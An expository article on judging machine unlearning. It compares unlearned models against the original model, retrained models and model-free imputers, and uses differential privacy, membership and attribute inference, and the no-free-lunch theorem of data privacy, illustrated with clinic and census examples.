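# Judging machine unlearning: the original model, a retrained model, or what could be predicted without any model

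## Machine unlearning and the three things it can be compared with

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training records' influence from a trained machine learning model. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang. Most early work responded to privacy law, especially the right to be forgotten in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. If a person withdraws her data after a company has trained a model on it, deleting the stored file does not change the model. Training a new model without her data would remove its influence, but this is too expensive for large models, so researchers look for ways to alter the existing model instead. Later authors extended the term to removing whole topics or behaviours, such as knowledge useful for making weapons. Triantafillou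 and colleagues prefer to call the removal of particular records' influence "untraining", but most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both.

Judging whether such a procedure has worked is harder. Suppose a clinic has a model that predicts diagnoses from the notes a doctor writes at admission. A patient with heart failure asks the clinic to remove her record from the model, and the clinic runs an unlearning procedure. Afterwards, an acquaintance enters her age, complaints and medication, and the model correctly returns heart failure. This answer doesn't show whether the model forgot her. It may still carry a trace of her record, but it may also have learned from thousands of other patients that people with her complaints and medication usually have heart failure. In that case, it would have given the same answer if she had never been a patient at the clinic.

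Hospital data suggest that a model can often predict a patient's diagnoses from other patients' records. In *REMEDI*, Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 30,257 intensive care admission records to predict which of ten common diagnoses, such as heart failure, applied to each patient. They then removed 64 records and retrained on the rest. On those 64 records, the retrained model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.62, against 0.63 for the original model. With a second language model, the scores were 0.55 after retraining and 0.57 before. These models had memorised little to begin with. The first scored 0.60 on patients it had never seen, hardly worse than on its training records. A model that fits its training data more tightly would show a wider difference.

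Researchers disagree about what should happen to such predictions. Triantafillou and colleagues hold that unlearning should remove only the knowledge added by training on the forgotten records, so a correct answer about a forgotten patient need not count as a failure. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 70,560 questions about 8,820 patients, and they expect an unlearned model to give uninformative answers about the patients it has forgotten. They wrote each question to be answerable only from that patient's note, which narrows the disagreement. But they found that forgetting some patients weakened the model's knowledge of others with the same condition.

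### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $D$ | all the training records |
| $F$ | the forget set: the training records whose influence has to go |
| $R = D \setminus F$ | the retained data: the training records that stay |
| $A$ | the training algorithm |
| $A(D)$ | the original model |
| $U$ | the unlearning procedure |
| $U(A(D), F)$ | the unlearned model |
| $A(R)$ | the retrained model, trained from scratch on the retained data alone |
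| $(v, t)$ | a person's record, split into the values $v$ that an attacker knows and the value $t$ that the attacker wants |

In the clinic, $F$ holds a single record, $v$ is the patient's age, complaints and medication, and $t$ is her diagnosis. Some unlearning procedures also use the retained data, which the notation leaves out for brevity.

Training usually starts from random weights and processes the records in random order, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. $A(D)$ and $A(R)$ therefore stand for probability distributions over models. For this reason, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten models without the forget set and used the spread among them as their reference.

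### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning is exact if $U(A(D), F)$ has the same distribution as $A(R)$. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) credits this ideal to Cao and Yang. Retraining meets it trivially, but other methods meet it with less computation. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that splits the training data into shards, trains a separate small model on each and combines the models. A deletion then requires retraining only one shard's model.

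The saving is even larger for some models. In ridge regression, a linear method, the weights depend on the data only through two sums, so the clinic could subtract the patient's terms from both sums and solve for the weights again. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to a longer pipeline in *Forgetting by Rewriting*. They made 2,400 deletion requests, and every result matched full retraining up to rounding error. However, exactness is a property of the new model only. In their experiments, an attacker with both the old and new models ranked a deleted record above another record between 89 and 98 per cent of the time. The team had deliberately overfitted these models so that there would be something to leak.

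Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be close. In the usual definition, $U$ achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if for every set $T$ of possible models

$$\Pr[U(A(D),F) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(R) \in T] + \delta,$$

$$\Pr[A(R) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),F) \in T] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no set of models is more than about 10.5 per cent more likely under one procedure than under the other. Retraining from scratch is $(0,0)$-unlearning, as *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) points out. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", gives a more general definition, in which the distance from the retrained model must stay below a threshold $\tau$. That distance can be measured between the models' weights or their behaviour. Many procedures for deep networks have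 no proven bound, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues call those heuristic.

None of these definitions sets a target for how well the unlearned model should predict the forgotten records. The retrained model fixes that, and its accuracy on a record depends on how far the original model had memorised it. Triantafillou and colleagues use a score from earlier work by Feldman, which for a record with input $x$ and label $y$ is

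$$\mathrm{mem}(x,y) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x)=y] \;-\; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{(x,y)\})}[f(x)=y].$$

A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because no model would call that cat a chair without having trained on the photograph. A patient with textbook heart failure scores close to zero, and retraining without her record changes very little. A patient with a rare disease may score high. The size of the forget set also matters. When Yong and colleagues removed every picture of one class from an image dataset, accuracy on that class fell from 98.65 per cent in the original model to zero in a retrained one, because the retrained model had nothing from which to learn the class.

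### What an outsider can infer

*Membership inference* is deciding whether a given record was in the training data. If a clinic trained a model only on people with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns that she has the disease. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, exploited the fact that models often respond differently, for instance with more confidence, to records they trained on. They trained imitation models on data they chose, so they knew which records had been used, and fitted a classifier to tell used from unused records by the models' output. On hospital discharge records, the classifier was right more than 70 per cent of the time. A simpler test in *REMEDI* found almost nothing, scoring 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 against the first of its original models.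 If the original model already passes a test, passing it after unlearning is weak evidence that the procedure did anything.

*Attribute inference* is using a model to guess an unknown value in a partly known record. In the clinic, the model predicts the unknown value itself, so the acquaintance only has to read the output. If the attacker instead wants an input, such as the patient's ethnicity, and already knows the diagnosis, a common method is to try each possible value and keep the one that makes the model most confident of that diagnosis. One way to score such an attack, used in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), is to compare the attacker's accuracy on training records with the accuracy on other records from the same population. This isolates the risk that comes from being in the training data. By that measure, a successful attack on attributes implies a successful attack on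 membership.

*Differential privacy* is a guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the distribution of what a data holder releases. A randomised algorithm $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and every set $S$ of outputs, $\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in S]$. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a census respondent called Jessie, who is 52. The census counts 523 women of that age with her record, and 522 if another person's record replaces it. Someone who knew all the other records could use the exact count to work out that Jessie is one of these women. If the census bureau adds random noise, either dataset could produce 523, so the published figure reveals little about her. Jessie's record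 corresponds to the forget set in unlearning. A model trained with differential privacy already satisfies the approximate definition of unlearning for the removal of any single record. For $k$ records, the standard bound weakens to $k\varepsilon$.

An *imputer* guesses a record's unknown values from the population distribution and the record's known values, without access to any model trained on the data. Survey statisticians have filled gaps in questionnaires in this way since the 1970s. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, define the imputer as an adversary who picks the most probable value,

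$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_{t} \Pr[t \mid v].$$

Suppose that 60 per cent of women with the patient's age, complaints and medication have heart failure. An acquaintance who knows this figure guesses that the patient has heart failure, and is right, without using the clinic's model. In attribute inference, an attacker has the same aim and starting knowledge but can also use the model.

### The question each comparison answers

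Comparing the unlearned model with the original one shows how much the procedure changed the model, but not whether the change was right, since damage is also a change. To judge that, Yong and colleagues use retrained models, which show what the clinic's model would have been like without the patient's record. Comparison with the imputer, a baseline that uses no model, shows what releasing the model adds to population knowledge.

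The last two baselines correspond to an older distinction in privacy theory. One can compare an attacker's beliefs about a person before and after a release, or compare the attacker's beliefs after a release that used her data with those after a release that did not. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) illustrates the difference with an insurer who learns from a clinical study that smoking is linked to lung disease and raises premiums for all smokers, including one called Alice. The insurer's beliefs about Alice change greatly after the study, but they are almost the same as they would have been if the study had excluded her, because it would still have found the link.

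Kifer and colleagues consider the before-and-after comparison faulty because it treats any general discovery as a privacy violation. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, take the same view. The comparison is also impractical, since any useful model adds something to what people already knew. Shokri and colleagues mention this obstacle, and the no-free-lunch theorem of data privacy makes it precise. Yet a person whose condition is revealed may not care which data revealed it. Jayaraman and Evans agree with Graham Cormode's earlier argument that a model poses a privacy risk whenever it makes guesses about an individual more accurate, whether or not her data was used in training. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, would prefer a model that trained on a person's data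 but is certified not to reveal private information about her to one that never trained on her data and may reveal it anyway.

The comparisons become easier to set side by side in bits. Let $p_U$ be the probability that an attacker with the unlearned model gives to the true value $t$, $p_R$ the probability given by an attacker with the retrained model, and $p_I$ the probability given by the imputer. Then

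$$\text{imputer gap} = \log_2 \frac{p_U(t \mid v)}{p_I(t \mid v)}, \qquad \text{retraining gap} = \log_2 \frac{p_U(t \mid v)}{p_R(t \mid v)}.$$

Suppose the acquaintance assigns heart failure a probability of 0.8 using the original model and 0.5 using either the unlearned or the retrained model, while an imputer using public health statistics assigns it 0.25. The acquaintance then loses about 0.68 bits through unlearning. The retraining gap is zero and the imputer gap is one bit. That bit need not come from the patient's record, because the clinic's model may contain more information about heart failure in general than public statistics do. An imputer with the true population distribution would do at least as well as a retrained model on average over patients, but public statistics are coarser than that distribution.

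Suppose the clinic pushes its procedure further, until the acquaintance can assign a probability of only 0.25 to the true diagnosis. The imputer gap closes, and the retraining gap falls to minus one bit. This is over-erasure, because the model now does worse on the patient's record than it would have if she had never been in the training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that an outsider can detect this too.

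## The no-free-lunch theorem and what it says about a retrained model

The imputer in the clinic example fell one bit short of the retrained model because it used public statistics, which were coarser than the clinic's data. Even an imputer that knows the population distribution exactly can fall short by much more. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem of data privacy, which Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala published in 2011. They proved that for every useful way of releasing data, whether as a table, a noisy count or a trained model, there is some distribution of records under which an attacker can learn from the release a secret they could previously only have guessed at random.

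### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Measured in bits, this means the imputer gap should be zero for every person and every attacker. Dwork, in *Differential Privacy*, proved that a formal version of this goal cannot be achieved, and Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, extended the proof.

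Dwork and Naor explain the obstacle with a parable. Suppose people's exact heights are secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. With the database, the attacker can work out her height, but someone who has heard the same remark and has no access to the averages learns little.

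Their general proof replaces the remark with an encrypted copy of the secret. Suppose an analyst can work out from the release a string of facts $w$ that nobody could have predicted, and the secret $y$ is $\ell$ bits long. Dwork and Naor measure unpredictability by min-entropy, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability of the most likely value, and they require $w$ to have somewhat more than $3\ell$ bits of it. A procedure called a randomness extractor then extracts from $w$ a string $r$ of $\ell$ almost perfectly random bits. The attacker's hint is $y \oplus r$, which is the secret with a bit flipped wherever $r$ has a 1. The hint looks random by itself, but an attacker who also has the release can compute $r$ and recover the secret. If the release is noisy, an error-correcting code lets the attacker recover the same $r$ from an approximate $w$.

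Dwork and Naor concede that this attacker is "arguably contrived", but the attack needs little computation and adding noise does not stop it. It also works on people who are not in the database. If Gross had been in the database and had asked for her record to be removed, the curator could have recomputed the average without her, and the attacker would still have found her height almost exactly.

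### The theorem and its proof

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's attacker needs no hint. Instead, the attack depends on how the data came about.

Their measure of usefulness is the discriminant. Let $M$ be a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and produces a release. Its discriminant $\omega(k, M)$ is at least $c$ if there are $k$ datasets $D_1, \dots, D_k$ and $k$ disjoint sets of outputs $S_1, \dots, S_k$ such that

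$$\Pr[M(D_i) \in S_i] \ge c \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k.$$

An analyst who knows that the data are one of these $k$ datasets can then check which set the output falls into and name the right dataset with probability at least $c$. *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Machanavajjhala, 2012), a lecture on the theorem, gives the example of an algorithm that separates tables with fewer than 100 records from tables with more than a billion. For $k = 2$, its discriminant is 1. If the output does not depend on the data, the discriminant cannot exceed $1/k$.

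This usefulness requirement is easy to meet, since the $k$ datasets can be as different as one likes. Even a noisy count meets it. For example, the datasets could have $n$ records each and contain $n/k$, $2n/k$ and so on up to $n$ cancer patients. An algorithm could publish the number of patients after adding Laplace noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$, whose density is proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon|x|}$. The noise stays within $n/3k$ of zero with probability $1 - e^{-\varepsilon n/3k}$. For 3,000 records, ten datasets and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the discriminant is therefore above 0.9999.

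The theorem concerns a guessing game. Chance draws a dataset $D$ from a distribution $P$. The attacker knows $P$, sees the release $M(D)$ and has to guess the answer $q(D)$ to a sensitive question with $k$ possible answers, such as which of $k$ diseases Bob has. Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved that if $\omega(k, M) > 1 - \gamma$, then there is a distribution $P$ under which all $k$ answers are equally likely beforehand, yet the attacker guesses correctly with probability greater than $1 - \gamma$. (They write $\varepsilon$ for $\gamma$, which would clash with the $\varepsilon$ of differential privacy.)

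The proof starts with $k$ datasets that an analyst can tell apart using the release, numbered so that the answer to $q$ in $D_i$ is the $i$-th answer. Let $P$ give each dataset probability $1/k$, so that each answer also has probability $1/k$. When the output falls into $S_i$, the attacker gives the $i$-th answer, which is right with probability greater than $1 - \gamma$.

The $k$ datasets must also differ in their answers to $q$, a condition that Machanavajjhala's lecture omits. For example, an algorithm could publish all the data if Bob has the first of three diseases and a blank page otherwise. Its discriminant is 1, because an analyst can tell apart any three datasets in which Bob has the first disease. But an attacker who sees a blank page cannot tell which of the other two diseases Bob has, and so wins only two games in three. This problem hardly arises for a differentially private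 release, because changing Bob's record in $D_i$ raises the probability of an output outside $S_i$ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so one can give him whichever disease the proof requires.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala illustrate the theorem with a medical database. Bob's record holds a value $j$ between 1 and $k$, and the attacker knows that if Bob's value is $j$, the database contains $j \times 10{,}000$ cancer patients. A hospital publishes the number of cancer patients with Laplace noise of scale 10. One person changes the true count by at most one, so this release is differentially private with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a strict setting. The attacker rounds the published figure to the nearest multiple of 10,000 to recover $j$. The guess is wrong only if the noise exceeds 5,000, which has probability at most $e^{-500}$.

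### Some distributions, not all

By the theorem, for every useful release there is *some* distribution under which the attack works. This is weaker than how people sometimes summarise it, as a proof that no release protects anyone from an attacker who knows the distribution. Under many other distributions, the same release is harmless. For example, suppose the patients' records are independent and Bob's value is again uniform. The attacker still knows the distribution, but the noisy count now changes the odds between any two of Bob's possible values by a factor of at most $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1.

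Bob loses his secret because his value is tied to the records of tens of thousands of other people, and the hospital published a fact about them. Knowing the distribution does not reveal the secret in either situation, since the imputer also has the distribution and wins the game with probability $1/k$.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala showed that guaranteeing privacy under all distributions leaves almost no room for usefulness. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* that Dwork and Naor's impossibility result is different. It holds even for a single, publicly known distribution, because a hint combined with the released output can reveal private information.

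They made this cost exact with a definition called free-lunch privacy. It requires that for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$, however different, and every set $S$ of outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

Differential privacy demands this only of datasets that differ in one record. Under free-lunch privacy the discriminant has a ceiling:

$$\omega(k, M) \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{k - 1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

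To see why, suppose that $M(D_i)$ falls into $S_i$ with probability at least $c$ for every $i$. Then $M(D_1)$ must fall into each of the other sets with probability at least $e^{-\varepsilon}c$. The sets are disjoint, so $c + (k-1)e^{-\varepsilon}c \le 1$, and rearranging gives the ceiling. For $k = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the ceiling is about 0.525. An analyst could choose any two datasets, even one in which everybody has cancer and one in which nobody does, and still have hardly more than an even chance of telling from the release which is real.

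In the lecture, Machanavajjhala calls the same definition "assumptionless privacy" and notes that a count would need noise about as large as the database to satisfy it. With a million records and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Laplace noise would need a scale of ten million. A diagnostic model that met this standard would be equally useless, because its predictions would have to be nearly the same whether all or none of the patients in its training data had heart failure.

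Saeidian and colleagues are more optimistic about protection under every distribution, but they count a secret as disclosed only if an attacker can become completely certain of it. By that definition, a release discloses nothing under any distribution if there is a finite limit on how much likelier an output can be under one dataset than under another. The noisy cancer count meets this condition if the database has a maximum size. This guarantee would help Bob little, because his attacker is wrong with probability at most $e^{-500}$.

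### What differential privacy promises instead

Differential privacy replaces Dalenius's goal with a relative one, which concerns only the effect of a person's own record. Dwork and Naor stress that a harmful disclosure about her can still occur. Differential privacy guarantees only that including her data will not cause the disclosure, and that she could not have prevented it by withholding her data.

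Kasiviswanathan and Smith bounded how much an attacker's beliefs can differ between the real world and a hypothetical one, a comparison they illustrated with Alice and her insurer. In the hypothetical world, the data holder replaces one person's record with a fixed default value before producing the output. The attacker knows this and updates by Bayes' rule on the same output as in the real world. If the release is $\varepsilon$-differentially private, the attacker's probability for any statement about the data differs between the two worlds by at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, which is about 0.105 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The bound holds for every starting belief and every output.

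It depends on comparing probabilities by their ratio. Kasiviswanathan and Smith consider a weaker rule that lets probabilities differ by a small fixed amount, such as $1/n$ for $n$ people. An algorithm that picks one person at random and publishes their full record would satisfy this rule.

Kifer and colleagues use a different second world, in which they replace the person's record with a random draw from what the attacker would believe about her after seeing everyone else's records. The substitute record contains only what the rest of the data imply about her. Under $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, the attacker's probability for any value of her record is within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ of what it would be in the second world. In bits, the difference is at most $\varepsilon / \ln 2$, or 0.14 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

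This holds even for attackers with absurd beliefs, but it fails for popular relaxations of differential privacy. In an example that Kifer and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a dataset contains Jessie and 99 other people, all of them Hispanic. An attacker wrongly believes that none of the other 99 is Hispanic and gives Jessie a 1 per cent chance of being Hispanic. The data holder adds Gaussian noise to the number of Hispanic people and publishes the result, 101.3. Under the attacker's beliefs, the true count can only be zero or one. Both make the published figure very unlikely, but a count of one fits better, so the attacker becomes almost certain that Jessie is Hispanic. If a substitute record had replaced Jessie's, the attacker would have stayed at 1 per cent. Kifer and colleagues regard this as a perceived breach, not a real one, and for the relaxed definitions they prove guarantees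 that assume the attacker's starting belief is correct.

Machanavajjhala shows that differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on how far a release can move an attacker from their earlier beliefs, if the attacker thinks that people's records are independent. Bob's attacker does not think they are, and goes from a probability of $1/k$ to near certainty about Bob's value even though the hospital's release satisfies differential privacy. The attacker would have become just as certain if the hospital had replaced Bob's record with a default value.

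### Applying the proof to a retrained model

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's paper came out four years before the term "machine unlearning" appeared, but their proof carries over to a retrained model with little change. The version below applies their theorem and is not a result from the unlearning literature.

Take a training algorithm $A$ whose discriminant is at least $1 - \gamma$. Then there are $k$ retained datasets $R_1, \dots, R_k$ and disjoint sets of models $T_1, \dots, T_k$ such that $A(R_i)$ falls into $T_i$ with probability at least $1 - \gamma$. Now take $k$ possible versions of the record to be forgotten, $(v, t_1), \dots, (v, t_k)$. They differ only in the value that the attacker wants. Pair each version with one retained dataset, so that the full training data are

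$$D_i = R_i \cup \{(v, t_i)\},$$

and let each pair occur with probability $1/k$.

The imputer knows this distribution and $v$. Every $t_i$ is equally likely given $v$, so the imputer is right with probability $1/k$. The clinic retrains the model. An attacker who finds that the new model lies in $T_i$ guesses $t_i$ and is right with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, even though the new model was trained without the forgotten record.

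The condition about differing answers, which the blank-page algorithm violated, is not a problem in this version because the forgotten record is not part of the retained data. One can therefore pair any version of the record with any retained dataset without affecting the model.

The imputer gap follows from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory that relates the chance of a wrong guess to the remaining uncertainty. For an attacker who reasons by Bayes' rule, the average gap satisfies

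$$\mathbb{E}[\text{imputer gap}] \ge \log_2 k - h(\gamma) - \gamma \log_2 (k-1),$$

where $h(\gamma) = -\gamma \log_2 \gamma - (1-\gamma)\log_2(1-\gamma)$. With $k = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.01$ the average gap is at least 3.2 bits, out of a possible 3.3. The retraining gap is zero, because the attacker's model *is* the retrained model.

Approximate unlearning barely changes the result. If a procedure achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning, the unlearned model falls outside $T_i$ with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}\gamma + \delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the attacker is still right at least 98.8 per cent of the time.

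Suppose Bob asks the hospital to delete his record, and the hospital recomputes its count without him. The true count falls by at most one. The imputer still has a one in ten chance of guessing $j$ from the ten possible values, and the attacker still finds $j$ by rounding to the nearest multiple of 10,000.

A definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies cannot also keep the imputer gap small under every distribution, unless the models are useless. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* similarly distinguishes matching retraining, which determines the outputs, from privacy, which must limit what people can infer from them. It considers sequences of releases, where an attacker sees the model before and after a deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that, for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few of the people in the data can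 use their deletions to reconstruct nearly everybody else's records from such a sequence. This works against any unlearning method whose definition is satisfied by perfect retraining. The attack on Bob, by contrast, needs only one release, made after his record is deleted.

The extent of this danger depends on the distribution. The extreme pairing in the proof is only one possibility, and there are three cases to distinguish.

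### Independent records from a known distribution

Suppose that the attacker knows the population distribution and that people's records are independent draws from it. The retained data then contain no information about the forgotten patient, and neither does a model trained on them:

$$\Pr[t \mid v, A(R)] = \Pr[t \mid v].$$

The retrained model adds nothing to the imputer's prediction. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of similar women have heart failure, so the attacker assigns this patient a 0.6 probability of having it, with or without the retrained model. The retraining gap and the imputer gap are equal, and a clinic that retrains has met Dalenius's standard for this patient.

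*Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2017) studies the largest factor by which seeing a release can change the probability an attacker assigns to a value of a person's record. When records are independent, the differential privacy parameter determines this factor. A retrained model does not use the forgotten record, so the parameter for that record is zero and seeing the model does not change the attacker's probability.

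Saeidian and colleagues base their account of usefulness on the same observation. An insurer who already knows the true rates of lung disease among smokers and non-smokers learns nothing about Bob's risk from accurate estimates of those rates. In their view, an analyst who knows the population perfectly has nothing legitimate left to learn from the data.

Independence has to hold given everything else the attacker knows, including hints of the kind Dwork and Naor describe. Suppose a nurse mentions that the forgotten patient had the same diagnosis as the patient admitted just before her, whose record remains in the data. For someone who has heard this, the two records are no longer independent, even if the diagnoses were medically unrelated.

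### Correlated records

If the forgotten record is correlated with the retained ones, a retrained model can provide almost everything an attacker learns about it, as in Bob's case. The group of correlated records can be much smaller than in that case. Suppose the patient has an identical twin whose record stays in the data, and $t$ is a genetic variant that half the population carries. The imputer gives the variant a probability of 0.5. If the retrained model has memorised the twin's record, an attacker who knows about the twin can extract from the model whether the twin has the variant, and so learn whether the patient has it.

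Differentially private training limits such inferences when few people are involved. If the patient's value is linked to the records of $m$ people in the retained data and to no others, changing it affects at most $m$ training records, so the attacker's probability can rise by a factor of at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$. For five relatives and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is 1.65, or 0.72 bits. Changing Bob's value by one changes 10,000 records, which gives a factor of $e^{1000}$, too large to be a useful limit. Dwork and Naor expected the protection to disappear for large groups, because statistical databases are supposed to publish facts about large groups.

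Between these extremes, the attacker's gain can rise suddenly. Ghosh and Kleinberg analysed yes-or-no data in which people's values never correlate negatively, as is typical of heredity and contagion. They found an exact correspondence with the physics of magnets, where many weak interactions can combine to align a whole system. As $\varepsilon$ increases from zero, the attacker's possible gain grows slowly at first, then can rise sharply at a critical value. The more people there are, the closer this rise comes to a sudden jump. A sum with Laplace noise, which is a very common kind of release, allows the largest gain. Ghosh and Kleinberg also proved that the gain stays small when correlations are weak or local. Their results also apply to a retrained model if the clinic trained it with differential privacy, since leaving out one person's record doesn't remove that privacy guarantee.

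Bob's ten thousand companions are artificial, but Machanavajjhala's lecture gives more natural sources of correlation, such as a social network. Suppose its owner publishes a noisy count of the links between two communities, and the secret is whether Bob and Alice are linked. One early friendship between the communities can lead to many more. In some models of how networks grow, its effect on the final count increases at least in proportion to the size of the network, so noise of a fixed scale cannot hide it. Deleting Bob and Alice's link and recounting would still include any later friendships it led to.

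Earlier publications can also make records dependent on one another. In another of Machanavajjhala's examples, the data holder sorts records into a two-by-two table and publishes the exact row and column totals, perhaps because the law requires it. If the data holder later publishes the four cells with Laplace noise, an attacker can use the totals to turn each noisy cell into a separate estimate of any other. Averaging the four estimates cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter, and larger tables allow more averaging. Similarly, if a clinic published exact totals before deleting the patient's record, anyone who can recover the totals for the remaining records from the retrained model can subtract them from the published totals to obtain hers.

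The deletion process can itself create a correlation between the deleted record and the retained data. Someone may learn something about the patient from the original model and then ask the clinic to add or remove other records based on it. The retained data then contain a trace of her record, and retraining on them preserves it. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) proves that when people can base their requests on previously released models, no procedure can guarantee deletion unless the released models also protect the privacy of the remaining records.

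### An unknown distribution

Attackers seldom know the population distribution exactly. Suppose that the share of women like the patient who have heart failure is either 20 or 80 per cent, and the attacker considers both equally likely. Without the clinic's model, the attacker estimates her probability of heart failure at 0.5. The attacker learns the true share from a retrained model based on data from thousands of similar women, and if that share is 80 per cent, the estimate rises to 0.8. Averaged over both possible shares and diagnoses, the attacker gains 0.28 bits of information about her diagnosis.

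In this case, the attacker learns the distribution itself from the model. If the records are independent once the distribution is fixed, the attacker can learn no more about the patient from a model trained on the retained data than from a full description of the distribution. The patient still has a one in five chance of not having heart failure, and no amount of retained data will reduce it. In Bob's case no such uncertainty remained, because the attacker knew the distribution from the start and the correlation with other patients completely determined Bob's value.

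Most writers on differential privacy have this case in mind when they defend statistical inference. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* responds to a study by Kenny and colleagues, who used census data to predict people's race or ethnicity from their surname and address. In tests on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, predictions based on differentially private census data appeared as accurate as those based on the 2010 census figures. Kenny and colleagues took this as a sign that the protection had failed. The reply is that the predictor captures a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, so the prediction for the same woman may change if she moves across the country. Whether a person can still object to such predictions is a separate question. For unlearning, the result suggests that removing one respondent's record would not noticeably change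 the predictions.

Ghosh and Kleinberg add that a model may contain private details of its training data even if its predictions seem harmless. For example, researchers studying smoking might examine how the risk of cancer varies with age, diet, lifestyle and family history, and publish a model made up of more than a thousand decision trees. An attacker who inspects the trees may learn about particular retained patients as well as about the population. If one of those patients is related to the forgotten patient, the problem of correlated records arises again.

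### An imputer that also has the retained data

An attacker with the retrained model can outperform the imputer only because the imputer lacks the retained data $R$. If the imputer also has $R$ and predicts with $\Pr[t \mid v, R]$, it can always do at least as well as the attacker on average, because it can run the training algorithm on $R$, obtain a model from the same distribution as the attacker's, and make whatever guess the attacker would make.

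Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Apart from $R$, the retrained model depends only on the random choices made during training, and these have nothing to do with the patient. So

$$\Pr[t \mid v, R, A(R)] = \Pr[t \mid v, R],$$

and someone who already has the retained data learns nothing more about $t$ from the model. Averaged over patients, datasets and training runs, the three predictors come in a fixed order:

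$$\mathbb{E}\log_2 \Pr[t \mid v] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\log_2 \Pr[t \mid v, A(R)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\log_2 \Pr[t \mid v, R].$$

The first difference is the information about $t$ that the retrained model adds, and the second is the information about $t$ that training on the retained data loses. Neither difference can be negative.

The ordering holds on average, and an attacker with the model may do better on a particular patient by luck. It also assumes that everybody starts from the correct distribution and updates properly. An acquaintance who simply believes the clinic's model may do worse than the imputer. If the imputer's beliefs about the population are wrong, the Bayesian argument doesn't apply, but the imputer can still train a model and copy the attacker.

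The examples above give the following probabilities for the true value:

| Case | Imputer | Attacker with the retrained model | Imputer with the retained data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent records, known distribution (the patient has heart failure, as do 60 per cent of similar women) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correlated records (Bob, with ten possible values) | 0.1 | almost 1 | 1 |
| Unknown distribution (the patient has heart failure, and the true share is 80 per cent) | 0.5 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |

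The imputer with the retained data is close to the second world of Kifer and colleagues, in which a draw from $\Pr[t \mid v, R]$ replaces the patient's real value. Their bound limits how much even the original model can add to what an attacker knows if the attacker already has all the other records. If the clinic trained the model with $\varepsilon$-differential privacy, the attacker's probability for the patient's true diagnosis can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times this imputer's, a gain of $\varepsilon / \ln 2$ bits.

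If the imputer uses only population knowledge and is not trained on the retained data, the original model can beat it by a wide margin, and so can a model that has not properly unlearned the record. That advantage may come entirely from other people's records. If the imputer makes the best use of the retained data, a consistent advantage over it can only come from the forgotten record.

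## The imputer: predicting a record without the model

In practice, most attackers have to build an imputer from limited data, such as published statistics or records from another hospital. How far the clinic's model outperforms that imputer depends on the attacker's data as well as on the model.

### Two attackers who differ only in the model

The imputer names the most probable value of $t$ given the known values $v$. An attribute-inference attacker also uses the model $M$:

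$$\hat{t}_I = \arg\max_t \Pr[t \mid v], \qquad \hat{t}_A = \arg\max_t \Pr[t \mid v, M].$$

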